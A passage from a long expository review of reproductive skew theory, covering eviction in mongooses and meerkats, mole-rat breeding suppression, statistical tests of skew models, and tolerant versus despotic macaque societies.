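Cant and colleagues offer two reasons why the threat of eviction fails to deter subordinate females from breeding. An evicted female who is pregnant can usually rejoin the group by aborting, so she may as well try to breed and give up only if the dominants evict her. Dominants also often evict females that are not pregnant, so not breeding does not guarantee safety.

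An example shows why the second reason matters. Suppose that breeding is worth 1 to each of two subordinates, that eviction is worth −3, and that the dominant evicts one of them if either breeds. If the dominant always evicts one that bred, each subordinate does better to hold back, whatever the other does. If the dominant picks at random, a subordinate that holds back while the other breeds has an even chance of eviction and expects to lose 1.5. If she breeds too, she expects to lose only 0.5. Both may then end up breeding, although both would have done better if neither had.

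The threat of eviction should work best where a dominant can tell which subordinate has broken the rules. Some fish live in groups ranked by size, in which each fish watches the one directly below it. Subordinates limit their own growth to avoid eviction, and observers rarely see evictions. Frequent eviction, as in banded mongooses, suggests that the threat is not working.

### Mole-rats and skew without obvious force

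Naked mole-rats live underground in colonies of up to several hundred. Only one female, the queen, breeds. The other females typically do not ovulate, according to *For the physiology of cooperative breeding, it's time to move beyond stress* (Edwards, 2022). The related Damaraland mole-rat also has one breeding female per colony. Most members of either species will probably never reproduce.

Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that the queen's aggression keeps her subordinates under constant stress, which blocks their reproduction. Medger (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Stress in an underground empire*. Laboratory studies had found no difference in stress hormones between breeders and non-breeders, but she thought field studies and work on other social mole-rats still pointed to stress as an important cause. Replies by Edwards and by Hart, Bennett and Voigt (2022), in *Social stress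 is unlikely to play a major role in reproductive suppression*, disputed this.

Medger's case drew partly on meerkats, which do not support it very well. Young and colleagues found the effects of stress in females that the dominant had driven out, while subordinates living in the group had about the same stress hormone levels as dominants. A mole-rat worker that never ovulates stays in her colony, so her situation differs from that of a temporarily evicted meerkat.

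The laboratory results don't settle the matter either. *Elevated glucocorticoid concentrations during gestation* points out that comparing averages could miss stress that dominants inflict briefly on a few likely breeders. But it adds that dominants may not need to stress subordinates that refrain from breeding entirely. Naked mole-rat workers may be like this, because most have little chance of founding a colony elsewhere. Still, some workers begin to show signs of fertility when the queen is heavily pregnant and less mobile, and a few go on to breed.

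If the critics are right, the most unequal mammal societies may involve less active suppression than the far more equal groups of banded mongooses. The amount of skew would then be a poor guide to how much force maintains it. Mole-rats also give the weakest support to the idea that helpers get a share of the breeding when dominants depend on them, because a queen relies on a large workforce and almost none of its members breed.

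### What decades of records and short experiments can each show

Some facts about suppression emerge only over many years. Observers needed more than 12 years to record 31 evictions of banded mongooses. In one or two seasons they might have seen none, or only evictions in which every female came back. Comparing a daughter's prospects as a helper and as a challenger depended on knowing how a dominant meerkat's success changes with age. It rises for the first two or three years after she takes over, then declines. One season of observation would not show whether a dominant's success was rising or declining.

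Researchers could not tell from two decades of meerkat records alone whether large groups had more evictions because they had more mouths to feed or because they had more potential rivals. Feeding ten dominants an egg a day helped to separate these explanations. The contraceptive injections also ruled out the possibility that weak dominants were failing at both breeding and control.

Experiments and long-term observation also depend on each other. The contraception experiment followed pups for about three months, too short a time to tell whether the heavier ones went on to have more young. Bell and colleagues could argue that the heavier pups probably would, because other work on the population had already linked adult size to a meerkat's chance of becoming dominant. The experiment also showed that dominants evict infertile females less often, but not whether those females later gained by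 staying, for instance by inheriting the top position. Answering that would require following them for the rest of their lives.

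## How well the models predicted who breeds

Besides the experiments and long-term projects, biologists have run dozens of smaller tests of skew theory since the 1990s. Most measured skew in a few dozen groups of one species and checked whether it varied with the factors in the formulas, and usually it did not. Biologists still disagree about whether the theory is wrong, the tests were too weak, or animals do not adjust their shares from group to group.

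### How a test works

To identify parents, researchers compare DNA from small tissue samples taken from the adults and young in each group. A bird or mammal inherits one version of each stretch of DNA from its mother and one from its father, so a chick that carries versions 3 and 7 at some site cannot be the young of a female that carries 2 and 5. Male ants, bees and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and carry only their mother's versions. Comparing enough sites usually leaves one likely mother and one likely father, although close relatives can be hard to tell apart. Researchers then count each adult's young and calculate the group's skew.

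The same samples show how closely the adults are related. Competitive ability and the outside option are harder to measure. Researchers often use body size or weight as a sign of competitive ability, and they may estimate the outside option from the breeding success of lone animals or the supply of nest sites. The formulas predict how skew should change as each factor increases:

| Factor that increases | Concession model | Restraint model | Simple tug-of-war |
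|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Skew rises | Skew falls | Little change |
| Subordinate's outside option | Skew falls | Skew rises between relatives, no change between strangers | No change |
| Group productivity | Skew rises | Skew falls | No change |
| Dominant's competitive advantage | No change | No change | Skew rises |

### An early success and a disputed wasp

In a 2001 review of the early insect tests, Reeve and Keller concluded that in small colonies, where one female could plausibly control all the breeding, the concession model explained skew, group size and aggression better than any rival model.

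A 1998 study of the paper wasp *Polistes bellicosus* by Jeremy Field and colleagues did not fit the models so easily. Across whole nests, skew had no link with relatedness. Within pairs of wasps, closer relatives shared breeding more evenly, the opposite of what the concession model predicts. Larger wasps had no advantage. Skew was higher in larger groups and lower where subordinates were less aggressive, and no skew model had predicted either pattern. Nonacs and Hager use this study to illustrate how confusing the literature had become, since biologists first read it as evidence against skew theory and Reeve and Keller later reinterpreted it as support.

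Extensions of the concession model make it easier to reinterpret results in this way. Reeve and Keller point out that the staying incentive is a share of the group's present and future young, so a subordinate that may inherit the nest might get very little now. If several dominants compete for the same helper, relatedness should not affect skew. It should also have little effect on a subordinate's share in a group that has stopped growing because another member would bring no benefit. In such a group, each subordinate's share is roughly the proportion of the output that the last member adds. If three wasps could rear 9 young and four could rear 10, each subordinate needs about 10%, whether or not it is related to the dominant, as long as output rises fairly steadily around that group size.

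These extensions are all reasonable, but together they allow a missing link with relatedness to count either for or against the theory.

Even a successful prediction may have another explanation if dominants lack the control the concession model assumes. Among dwarf mongooses, older subordinate females breed more than younger ones. They are also more likely to leave, so dominants could be conceding them a larger share to keep them. But older females are probably also harder to suppress, and would then breed more even if dominants conceded nothing. In meerkats, according to Nonacs and Hager's summary, skew was lower when subordinates were in better condition, as a struggle over breeding would predict. But it was higher when subordinates were older, even though they probably had better prospects elsewhere, which should lower skew under the concession model.

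### Three predictions that all the models share

Nonacs and Hager looked for predictions that nearly every model makes, so that a failure would count against the theory as a whole. They settled on three:

- The subordinate's share of the young should lie between *pmin* and *pmax*, because otherwise at least one animal would do better alone.
- Differences in relatedness between groups should affect skew, although the direction may vary.
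- Differences in competitive ability should affect skew as well.

They then sorted the published tests by how much each could reveal.

| What the researchers did | Example | Result overall |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for signs that a factor matters | Beetles that breed together shared reproduction at random, and larger ones had no advantage | Nearly any result fits some model |
| Correlated skew or aggression with the factors, across groups | The *Polistes bellicosus* study | Mostly no link |
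| Compared species or populations | Pukeko, choughs and ants | Fairly good predictions, especially from transactional models |
| Changed a factor by experiment | The spare breeding sites given to cichlids | Rarely clear support |
| Compared a subordinate's inclusive fitness in the group with its prospects outside | Acorn woodpeckers | Subordinates often did worse than they could have elsewhere |

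Researchers had tested 45 links within populations between skew or aggression and either relatedness or competitive ability. Of these, 34 were not significant, seven were negative and four were positive. Relatedness had no significant effect in 21 of 27 tests, and competitive ability had none in 13 of 18. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 45 tests, so the 11 observed suggest some real effects, though in both directions.

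The results also support conflicting models. The lack of a link between skew and competitive ability fits the transactional models, in which the animals do not compete for shares. But only three of 18 tests linked skew to productivity or the outside option, and this scarcity of links fits the tug-of-war model. Nonacs and Hager concluded that animals do not track these factors to adjust their shares. They called the evidence a strong rejection of all current skew models as predictors of how group members divide breeding.

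The models' predictions about the limits on skew were no more accurate. Four studies had estimated whether subordinates gained at least as much inclusive fitness in the group as they could expect outside it, and only the one on moorhens found that they did. In acorn woodpeckers, some females seemed likely to do better by leaving. In a carpenter bee, subordinates bred too little to justify staying, but they did not forage either, and may have been waiting to inherit the nest. The fourth study covered 11 populations of five wasp species. The models correctly predicted whether wasps would cooperate in 10 of them, since full sisters gain enough from the group's extra output to stay even if they never breed. Cousins and strangers would have done better elsewhere, yet paper wasp groups often contain them.

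Some of the tests may have measured the wrong thing. Researchers usually assumed that wasps use aggression to compete for breeding, but it may instead regulate how active the nest is. When researchers removed some of the brood from *Polistes dominula* nests, subordinates laid more eggs and skew fell, but aggression did not change. In another experiment, they removed the dominant, and the subordinate that replaced her laid as many eggs as the dominant had, without a struggle over the succession. Many of these wasps were unrelated, which made no difference.

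### Why populations were easier to predict than groups

Skew theory's strongest support came from comparing mother–daughter groups with single-generation groups. Nonacs and Hager describe work by Reeve and Keller on 17 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 16 of them, skew was at least as high in mother–daughter groups as in single-generation groups. Among 22 bird and mammal species, the 13 that breed only in mother–daughter groups all had complete skew, while the two that breed only in single-generation groups shared reproduction. Of the seven species that form both kinds of group, five could share breeding in single-generation groups, but their mothers and daughters never shared it.

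Comparisons of populations within a species gave more mixed support. The pukeko, a New Zealand swamphen, had higher skew in the population where nesting alone was harder. Skew also increased with relatedness among females, as the concession model predicts, but it seems to have decreased with relatedness among males. The difficulty of nesting alone may also have affected group size and the number of young reared, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the outside option.

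White-winged choughs, Australian birds that breed in groups, formed coalitions of less closely related birds after a severe drought, and skew fell. Lower skew among less related birds fits the concession model. Nonacs and Hager count the effect of the drought as a failed prediction, because harsher conditions should make it harder to breed alone and so raise skew. But they point out that only relative productivity matters. If a drought halved the output of groups and lone breeders alike, every term in the *pmin* formula except relatedness would halve, and the subordinate's share would stay the same. The drought therefore counts against the model only if it hurt lone breeders more than groups.

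Research on the ant *Leptothorax acervorum* suggests why populations may be easier to predict. Queens share breeding more evenly in populations where they are less closely related. Within a population, though, skew hardly varies between colonies and does not respond to changes in the environment. The researchers suspected that fixed genetic differences between populations explain this pattern, rather than queens responding to their own circumstances.

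Natural selection can produce such a difference even if ants cannot tell sisters from strangers. If queens in a population usually live with close relatives, those that tolerate a breeding monopoly lose little on average, and tolerance can spread. A queen that happens to live with strangers will then tolerate a monopoly too, even though it harms her. A researcher who compared colonies within that population would find no link between skew and relatedness, although relatedness had shaped the population's overall skew.

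These comparisons are better evidence that kinship matters than that dominants make concessions. Crespi (2008), in *Social conflict resolution, life history, and the reconstruction of skew*, points out that simpler ideas predict the same patterns. Animals should seldom give up breeding to help strangers, and they should stay in groups when independent breeding is difficult. Neither idea requires a dominant to offer anything in return for help. Incest avoidance could also explain much of the difference between mother–daughter groups and others, since a daughter living with her father and brothers may have no suitable mate.

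Crespi also looked at 14 species of cooperatively breeding birds. Four of the seven species without obvious competition over breeding had moderate or high skew, compared with one of the seven with obvious competition. He thought this might mean that aggression by subordinates reduces skew in ways the models do not cover. The evidence is weaker than he presented it, because his manuscript gives a probability of 0.09 from Fisher's exact test, and the test actually gives about 0.27 for these counts.

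### Effects that single studies may have missed

A study that finds no significant link may be too small to detect one. Olivier's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Individual differences and variation in the reproductive strategies of cooperative breeders*, therefore reviewed the tests again. Of 45 studies that compared skew with relatedness, 31 found no link. Only 16 of the 45 had enough published detail to calculate Hedges' *g*, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data and corrects for small samples. The mean was 0.53, so skew was about half a standard deviation higher among closer relatives. Leaving out the most extreme results lowered the mean to 0.38, which was still significantly above zero.

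Ten of the 16 studies had reported no significant link, but their mean effect was still 0.41. Many studies in this field were small enough to miss an effect of that size. Olivier's tables include wasp studies of 13, 15, 28 and 30 nests. If the true effect were 0.5 in every species, and every study compared 15 groups of close relatives with 15 groups of more distant ones, each study would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. About three-quarters would then report no link. The actual share reporting no link was 78% in Nonacs and Hager's review and 69% in Olivier's.

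Small samples do not explain all of the mixed results. If relatedness raised skew by the same amount everywhere, nearly all the significant results would be positive, but Nonacs and Hager list four studies in which skew fell as relatedness rose. One possible reason is that close relatives have similar fertility, and so produce similar numbers of young without any bargaining. The mean of 0.53 also comes from 16 studies whose results varied widely (standard deviation 0.80), and the calculation weighted small and large studies equally. It is reasonable evidence that relatedness often raises skew, but not that it does so in every species.

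### A reversed sign in the evidence on outside options

The subordinate's outside option matters most in Vehrencamp's argument, but it is one of the least tested factors. Olivier found only nine tests of its link with skew, compared with 45 for relatedness, and only one of the nine was on an insect. The nine results were split about evenly among a positive link, a negative link and no link.

The abstract of the chapter that reports these tests nevertheless describes the link as negative or absent, and takes this as support for the restraint and tug-of-war models. The concession model, not the restraint model, predicts a negative link. Under the *pmin* formula, a subordinate with better prospects elsewhere needs a larger share to stay, which lowers skew. In the earlier example of two strangers, raising *xs* from 0.1 to 0.6 reduces the dominant's share from 95% to 70%.

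The mistake seems to come from the notation. In Olivier's equations, *y* is the subordinate's share of the young, so skew falls as *y* rises. The diagram of the models' predictions shows a rise in *y* as a rise in skew, so its directions are reversed. A separate table in the thesis, summarising the original models, correctly lists a negative link under the concession model.

The same reversal affects the conclusion about relatedness. Olivier reads the positive average effect as evidence against the concession model in most circumstances. But under that model the dominant's share is

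(*k* − *xs* − *r* × *xd*) / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

In the concession model, the dominant's share of the young rises with relatedness whenever the two animals do better together than apart (*k* > *xs* + *xd*), until the dominant has all the young. The mean effect of 0.53 therefore supports the model.

The thesis also reports that 67.5% of results matched the tug-of-war model, 26.0% the concession model and 18.2% the restraint model, with some results matching more than one. That count used the predictions in the diagram, so the figures for the concession and restraint models are unreliable. The tug-of-war figure is probably inflated because that model predicts no link for several factors, so a study too small to detect a link counts in its favour.

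Olivier's extension of the models is still useful because it can link a subordinate's prospects elsewhere to how much it contributes at home. In apostlebirds, for example, older helpers contribute more and probably have better prospects outside, while in paper wasps, subordinates with better prospects forage less. The extension seldom changes the concession model's prediction about outside options. If a lone dominant rears one young, the prediction reverses only when relatedness, multiplied by the extra young the group rears for each extra young the subordinate could rear alone, is greater than the number the group would rear with a subordinate that could rear none alone. For full sisters with a relatedness of 0.5, the group would have to gain more than two young for every extra one the subordinate could rear alone. For full sisters in ants, bees and wasps, whose relatedness is 0.75, the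 figure is about 1.3. Between strangers, the prediction never reverses.

### What the failures mean

Crespi thought more testing of this kind would not settle the matter. He described a growing consensus that transactional models apply to few real situations, if any, and that biologists cannot gather enough data to test them critically. But if critical tests are impossible, the missing correlations cannot refute the models either. His case against concessions rests more on doubts about the models' main assumption. An animal can influence another by forcing it, penalising it or offering it benefits, and Crespi expects selection to favour force or the threat of force where possible, because this gives the animal the most control with the least loss to itself. A dominant would then concede breeding only when force could not secure the subordinate's help. This may be why clear examples of concessions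 are hard to find, although it does not show that they never occur.

Weak tests can explain why many studies didn't find the predicted link between skew and relatedness. The most direct evidence against the theory is that some subordinates stay when they would apparently do better elsewhere, and weak tests don't explain this as easily. Some of these subordinates may stand to inherit the nest, so counting their young in a single season would understate what they gain. Unrelated wasps tend to be near the top of the hierarchy, where their chances of inheriting are best. But in paper wasps, the estimated benefit of waiting to inherit seemed too small to explain why distant relatives and strangers stay.

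These subordinates may instead be following a rule that works well on average. Nonacs compared two kinds of hypothetical wasp, both of which sometimes misjudged who their relatives were. One kind set breeding shares according to perceived relatedness, as the transactional models predict. The other accepted complete skew, but cooperated only with wasps it took to be full sisters. The wasps that adjusted their shares always had higher inclusive fitness, but often by a trivial amount. Nonacs and Hager argue that such a small advantage might not outweigh the drawbacks of evolving better ways to recognise kin.

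This explanation fits the ants, and also the cichlids and bees whose breeding shares did not change when their prospects outside the group did. If it is right, Vehrencamp's argument still explains how populations evolve, but not how individuals bargain. However, almost any failure to adjust could be attributed to a rule that works on average. To test the explanation, researchers would have to show that the rule raised fitness in the conditions under which it evolved, and for most species they have not measured prospects outside the group even in present conditions.

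## Comparing tolerant and despotic primate species

Since the 1960s primatologists have compared species to explain why some monkeys live under strict rank orders and others hardly seem to have ranks. Most of this work measures female rank rather than breeding. It is still relevant to skew because, in its main theory, the socioecological model, how mildly dominants treat subordinates depends on whether subordinates can move to another group and whether dominants need them.

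### From food to rank

The model starts with predators. Monkeys that are active by day are safer in groups, which spot danger sooner and make each animal less likely to be the one caught. But group members must share food, and how they compete for it depends partly on how it is distributed. Richard Wrangham linked food to female relationships in 1980, Carel van Schaik expanded the argument in 1989, and Sterck, van Schaik and David Watts published a fuller version in 1997.

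If food is thinly scattered, or grows in patches large enough for the whole group, no female can keep the others away from it. Each finds less only because others have already eaten some, which biologists call scramble competition. If food grows in rich patches too small for everyone, a strong female can push others out, which is called contest competition.

Strong contest competition within a group makes high rank valuable. A female wins more often if she has allies, and her most reliable allies are her relatives, so females stay in the group where they were born and support their kin. A female that left would lose her allies and meet resistance in any group she tried to join. Groups therefore grow well beyond the best size for feeding before they split, and the larger size makes the contests worse. Where food is dispersed, high rank brings little extra food, so females have less reason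 to fight over rank and lose little by moving to another group.

Neighbouring groups may also fight over food, water or good ranges. All the females benefit from a victory, including any that stayed out of the fight. If the dominants take most of what the group wins, subordinates gain little by joining in. According to Sterck and colleagues, dominants that need this support should let subordinates feed regularly, and ranks would stay strict but dominants would enforce them more gently.

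| Type | Contest within group | Contest between groups | Females stay in birth group | Predicted ranks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal-Egalitarian | Weak | Weak | No | Vague or absent | Mountain gorillas |
| Resident-Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Yes | Vague or absent | Patas monkeys |
| Resident-Nepotistic | Strong | Weak | Yes | Strict, with relatives ranked together | Long-tailed macaques |
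| Resident-Nepotistic-Tolerant | Strong | Strong | Yes | Strict but mildly enforced | Crested macaques |

In the concession model, an unrelated subordinate gains nothing by being useful, but when primate groups fight each other she does, because she can hang back and the dominants cannot easily force her to join in. Yearling martins have a similar advantage in Bowles and Hammerstein's employment model, since the older male cannot control how hard they feed the chicks.

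### Squirrel monkeys, baboons and some exceptions

The best tests compare closely related species whose food is distributed differently. Common squirrel monkeys in Peru and red-backed squirrel monkeys in Costa Rica live in groups of similar size, have similar diets and face similar predators. But the Peruvian monkeys feed in fairly large fruit trees, while the Costa Rican ones feed mainly in extensive stands of small trees, each with a tiny crop. Fights over food were more than 70 times as common in Peru. As the model predicts, Peruvian females form alliances, have clear ranks and stay with their relatives, while Costa Rican females do none of these.

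Two populations of savannah baboons show the same contrast. In East Africa, where some food grows in concentrated patches, females have strict ranks, and high-ranking ones eat more. In a mountain grassland population with scattered food and no predators, females spread out so widely that they rarely interact, and they have no clear hierarchy. The East African baboons displaced each other from food 61 times as often per individual as the mountain baboons did.

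Strict ranks do not necessarily mean high skew. Sterck and colleagues compared females above and below the average rank in several species. Among long-tailed macaques, which have formal ranks, higher-ranking females had a birth rate 21% higher and 22% more surviving yearlings. Among Thomas langurs, which have no formal ranks, the differences were about 2% in each direction. The macaques' advantage could be important over many generations, but it is much smaller than a dominant meerkat's near-monopoly on breeding, so these macaque females are fairly egalitarian in Vehrencamp's sense.

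There was much less evidence for the prediction that dominants are gentler when they need their subordinates' help. Sterck and colleagues' table of 27 species and groups of species listed only the macaques of Sulawesi, Indonesia, as strict but tolerant. The only detailed field study of such a species was on crested macaques, whose groups competed with each other in lean seasons. But nobody had measured whether this competition was strong compared with competition within the groups, or whether dominants that needed more help in fights were gentler.

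Some species do not fit any of the four types. Hanuman langurs in areas heavily disturbed by people have linear female hierarchies, and rank strongly affects breeding, yet females do not form alliances to support their kin. Females could in theory move to another group, but residents resist newcomers and the disadvantages of moving seem to outweigh the benefits. Sterck and colleagues suggest that people have broken up the forest and removed predators, leaving the langurs crowded into groups that are too large. Such crowding could make a normally egalitarian species more despotic because females can no longer leave easily, which roughly follows from Vehrencamp's argument.

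Red howler monkeys in fragmented Venezuelan forest often evict females. Ring-tailed lemurs drive out particular females at Berenty, a crowded site in Madagascar, but not at the less crowded Beza Mahafaly. Sterck and colleagues therefore added habitat saturation, a shortage of places to move to, as a cause of despotism alongside food. They also added infanticide by males, which van Schaik (1996) had argued socioecologists should consider. Female gorillas may stay near a strong male to protect their infants, which would explain why they form groups despite having little to fear from predators.

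These additions make the model more realistic but harder to refute. Human disturbance may explain why the langurs don't fit, but a researcher could give the same explanation for almost any exception. Almost no study had successfully measured the size and spacing of food patches, so most tests inferred competition from the behaviour that competition was supposed to explain.

### Four grades of macaque

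Macaques are a harder test because their societies are otherwise so similar. The genus has up to 23 species, which eat mainly fruit and live in groups of several adult males and females. Males leave at maturity, while females stay with their relatives and support each other in conflicts. Yet the species differ greatly in aggression, dominance and favouritism towards kin (*Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*).

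The primatologist Bernard Thierry sorted them into four grades. Rhesus and Japanese macaques are in grade 1, the most despotic. Long-tailed macaques are in grade 2, Barbary and lion-tailed macaques in grade 3, and Tonkean and crested macaques, both from Sulawesi, in grade 4, the most tolerant. Researchers place a species by measures such as these:

- **Counter-aggression** is how often the victim of an attack fights back. A rhesus macaque usually submits or flees, while a crested macaque often retaliates.
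- **Reconciliation** is friendly contact between opponents within a few minutes of a fight. Researchers compare how often it happens after fights with how often the same two animals make contact at other times, since monkeys that spend all day together would often touch anyway.
- **Steepness** of rank runs from 0 (all pairs evenly matched) to 1 (the higher-ranking animal always wins), and researchers usually calculate it from the outcomes of contests in every pair. In a group of three in which the higher-ranking animal of each pair wins three-quarters of the contests, steepness is 0.5.

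*Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)* tested whether the top tolerance grade holds in the wild, in a Sulawesi nature reserve. The females' conflicts were mild, often went both ways and often ended in reconciliation, so the grade does not simply reflect life in captivity, where researchers have studied many tolerant macaques.

Grades of tolerance are still approximate. *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates* divided 12 species into despotic and egalitarian, and updated the lists after new data on Tibetan and Assamese macaques, classing both as despotic. It also reported that despotic species fight less often, so a group that rarely fights is not necessarily tolerant.

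### Food or shared ancestry

Food does not seem to determine whether a macaque species is tolerant or despotic, since all macaques eat mainly fruit. Captive primates also tend to keep their species' typical social structure when their food and surroundings change. When researchers gave concentrated food to captive hamadryas baboons, whose females normally have weak ranks, the females formed a linear hierarchy, but they still attacked both up and down the ranks and never developed formal dominance.

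Shared ancestry predicts macaques' dominance style better than the distribution of food does. Rhesus and Japanese macaques are close relatives with strict hierarchies, while the Sulawesi species, also close relatives of one another, are all tolerant. Clutton-Brock and Janson (2012) argued in *Primate socioecology at the crossroads* that, across primates, several features of groups are more closely linked to life history, reproductive strategies and ancestry than to food distribution. The socioecological model also predicts that females that fight more often will have more one-sided dominance relationships, but this does not hold reliably across species.

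Related species complicate any comparison because they are not independent cases. Suppose ten species in one branch of a family all have strict ranks and clumped food, while ten in another branch all have weak ranks and dispersed food. If the 20 species were independent, chance would produce a perfect match only about once in 90,000 tries. But if each branch inherited both its diet and its ranks from one ancestor, a single coincidence millions of years ago could explain the whole pattern.

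The usual solution is to compare close relatives that have come to differ, as the squirrel monkeys have, and count each pair as one case. If food and rank were unrelated, each pair would still have an even chance of differing in the predicted direction, so the squirrel monkeys and the baboons would both do so a quarter of the time. All five of five pairs would do so only about 3% of the time. The two comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than the 70-fold and 61-fold differences suggest, although detailed observations of how the monkeys feed make coincidence less likely.

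This solution doesn't help much with the most tolerant macaques. The Sulawesi species share both an ancestor and an island, so comparing them with mainland species cannot show whether they inherited their tolerance or developed it because of conditions on the island. Those conditions could include fights between groups that made dominants need their subordinates, as the model proposes. Even if the species inherited their tolerance, food could have been its original cause, since food could have shaped the ancestor's behaviour and its descendants could have kept that behaviour after their diets changed.

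Researchers disagreed about whether to repair the model or abandon it. Isbell and Young (2002) compared its rival versions and suggested how to test between them. Thierry (2008), in *Primate socioecology, the lost dream of ecological determinism*, doubted the whole project of explaining societies by ecology. A response, *The lost dream of ecological determinism* (2009), included the question "time to say goodbye" in its subtitle. As a compromise, Clutton-Brock and Janson recommended explaining group size, mating and female relationships separately, combining ecology with ancestry, and comparing primates with other mammals.

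Food appears to explain the differences among squirrel monkeys well and the macaque grades poorly. A single theory of both would need so many exceptions that it would predict very little, so it seems most sensible to explain them separately.

### Raising aggression and nothing else

Thierry thought that macaque traits vary together because they follow from a few inherited tendencies, mainly how intensely the animals fight and how strongly they favour kin. Hemelrijk used the simulation of fierce and mild species to test a simpler version of this idea, in which the animals had no relatives to favour and the species differed only in how intensely they fought.

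When one simulated animal comes close to another, it first runs an imaginary fight based on each one's capacity to win, and attacks only if it wins. After a real fight, the winner chases the loser a short distance, and both animals' capacities change, by more when the result is more surprising. Suppose two females in the fierce species have capacities of 12 and 4, which gives the stronger a 75% chance of winning. If she wins, her capacity rises by only 0.2. If she loses, it falls by 0.6 and her opponent's rises by the same amount. In the mild species, the corresponding changes are 0.025 and 0.075, so early luck matters much less.

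In the fierce species, a few lucky wins make later wins more likely, so the hierarchy steepens and losers drift outwards, leaving the dominants in the centre. Attacks become one-sided because low-ranking animals seldom expect to beat high-ranking ones. Fights also become rarer because the animals are farther apart, even though none of them has become less aggressive.

Hemelrijk counted 13 differences between the simulated fierce and mild groups, and she found similar results when she changed other settings, such as how far losers fled. Six of the 13 had been systematically observed in real macaques, and all six matched. The others were mostly predictions. One surprising prediction was that fierce females would outrank more of the males than mild females would, because a wide spread of ranks leaves some males near the bottom.

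A small inherited difference in fierceness could therefore produce all the traits of a despotic style, without a separate evolutionary reason for each. The simulation doesn't show that macaques came to differ this way, or explain why one species would be fiercer than another. Hemelrijk left that question open, though she suggested that harsh environments might be part of the answer. Food could still be important by making the ancestors of today's species fight harder.

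Losers in the simulation can always flee because the simulated world has no walls, so the result is weak evidence of how intense aggression would affect animals confined with a dominant.

### Cooperation among despotic macaques

*Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2026) complicates the contrast between tolerant and despotic species. The study covered 13 captive groups from six macaque species, spanning all four tolerance grades. In one experiment, two monkeys had to pull the ends of a single string at the same time to bring food within reach. If only one pulled, the string came loose.

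Hierarchies among adult females were steeper in the despotic species, as expected from Thierry's grades. The correlation between grade and steepness was −0.61 across ten groups, with an 89% interval from −0.87 to −0.11. When males and juveniles were included, the correlation weakened to −0.33 and the interval included zero. Some groups in grades 3 and 4 had hierarchies as steep as those in grades 1 and 2.

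Success on the string task fell as the grade rose, with a correlation of −0.85 across nine groups. Cooperation in the despotic groups was concentrated among a few partners. Only 32% of possible pairs in grade 1 ever succeeded together, compared with 89% in grade 4. Pairs cooperated more often if they were kin or tolerated each other near food. In a separate simulation, steep hierarchies produced fewer strong bonds, but those bonds lasted longer and formed almost entirely between animals of similar rank.

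The test of tolerance around food gave the opposite of what the grades predict. The researchers scattered peanuts over a plot sized to the group and recorded what proportion of the group was in it. A larger proportion tended to feed together in despotic species. The researchers suggest this may be because they tested whole groups, whereas the grades come from interactions between adult females.

Differences in housing could also have affected the results. The Japanese macaques came from a population of about 170 in a large forested enclosure, while the three crested macaque groups had between four and six members. Correcting statistically for group size can't do much with nine groups, especially when only one species represents the most tolerant grade. Some of the species are also related, which raises the same problem here as in other comparisons. Still, the study suggests that dominant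 monkeys may be more tolerant of a particular ally they need without becoming gentler to everyone else.

Comparisons within one species avoid the problem of ancestry. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* compared small South American monkeys whose group members share the care of infants. Captive marmosets get food from keepers, so they have less reason to compete and should be more tolerant. But they also need each other less, because they face no rival groups or predators and their infants are easier to carry and feed. The wild marmosets were more tolerant, which suggests that their need for each other mattered more than competition for food. This comparison comes closer than the macaque grades to testing whether subordinates get better treatment when they are needed, although wild and captive life differ in many other ways.

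### What rhesus macaques did after a hurricane

About 1,800 rhesus macaques live on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico, where they have no predators and staff provide unlimited food. On 20 September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the island's vegetation. Over the next few years, almost half of daytime temperature readings in exposed places were above 40°C. Shaded places were about 7°C cooler, so the remaining shade became vital.

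Rhesus macaques are in the most despotic grade, but they became more tolerant after the storm. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024) compared records from before and after the storm for 790 adults in seven groups. They had expected more fighting and less tolerance, since strong monkeys should be able to monopolise shade when it is limited to a few small patches. In the first year, the monkeys' average score for being within two metres of another monkey more than tripled, from 0.18 to 0.58. It remained above its earlier level for five years, while aggression fell.

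Crowding under the remaining trees probably doesn't fully explain the change. The total population had barely changed, and 41% of the close encounters recorded in the summer of 2019 took place in the open. Monkeys also spent more time near each other in the cool mornings, when they didn't need shade, and the monkeys that did this also tended to stay close in the hot afternoons.

Tolerance also became linked to survival after the storm. Of the 431 adults followed, 155 died, and each additional 13 or so companions was associated with a 42% lower risk of death (95% interval 14% to 60%). Among 617 adults followed before the storm, 111 died, and there was no such link. Monkeys that had become tolerant survived about as well as those that had always been tolerant. The lack of a link before the storm is evidence against the idea that healthy monkeys just find it easier to keep company.

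This is a rare case of a whole population changing its behaviour within one lifetime, so shared ancestry cannot explain it. A species' grade may limit its range of behaviour, with conditions affecting where its members fall within that range. But all seven groups went through the same storm, with no undamaged island for comparison.

Testard and colleagues think the monkeys' inability to leave the island may partly explain why they adapted as they did. By Vehrencamp's argument, animals that cannot leave should be easy to exploit. But the monkeys could not leave before the storm either, so it did not worsen their outside options. It changed how much they gained from being near one another. Shade also differs from fruit because a dominant monkey loses little by letting others into a patch of it, as long as there is room.

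The researchers measured closeness and aggression but did not report whether the hierarchy became less steep or whether low-ranking monkeys had more young. The macaques may have become more tolerant while keeping the same ranks and division of breeding.

Other animals have also spent more time together after disasters. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* describes short-term increases in social contact among Atlantic spotted dolphins and red-backed fairy-wrens, though displacement may have pushed some of these animals together. Lauren Brent, who led the macaque research, cautioned in the University of Exeter's announcement that some species may not be as flexible. The macaques had unlimited food throughout, so they had much less reason to fight after the storm than a wild population that had lost its trees.

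## Ethnography of small societies that restrain would-be rulers

Subordinates can resist a dominant even if they cannot leave and the dominant does not need them. Apes sometimes unite against a dominant, but these coalitions are usually small and short-lived, and apes form most of their coalitions to win or keep rank. In some human societies, nearly the whole community unites against anyone who tries to rule it. The evidence comes mainly from ethnography, the descriptions that anthropologists write after living with a people for months or years.

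### Followers who dominate their leaders

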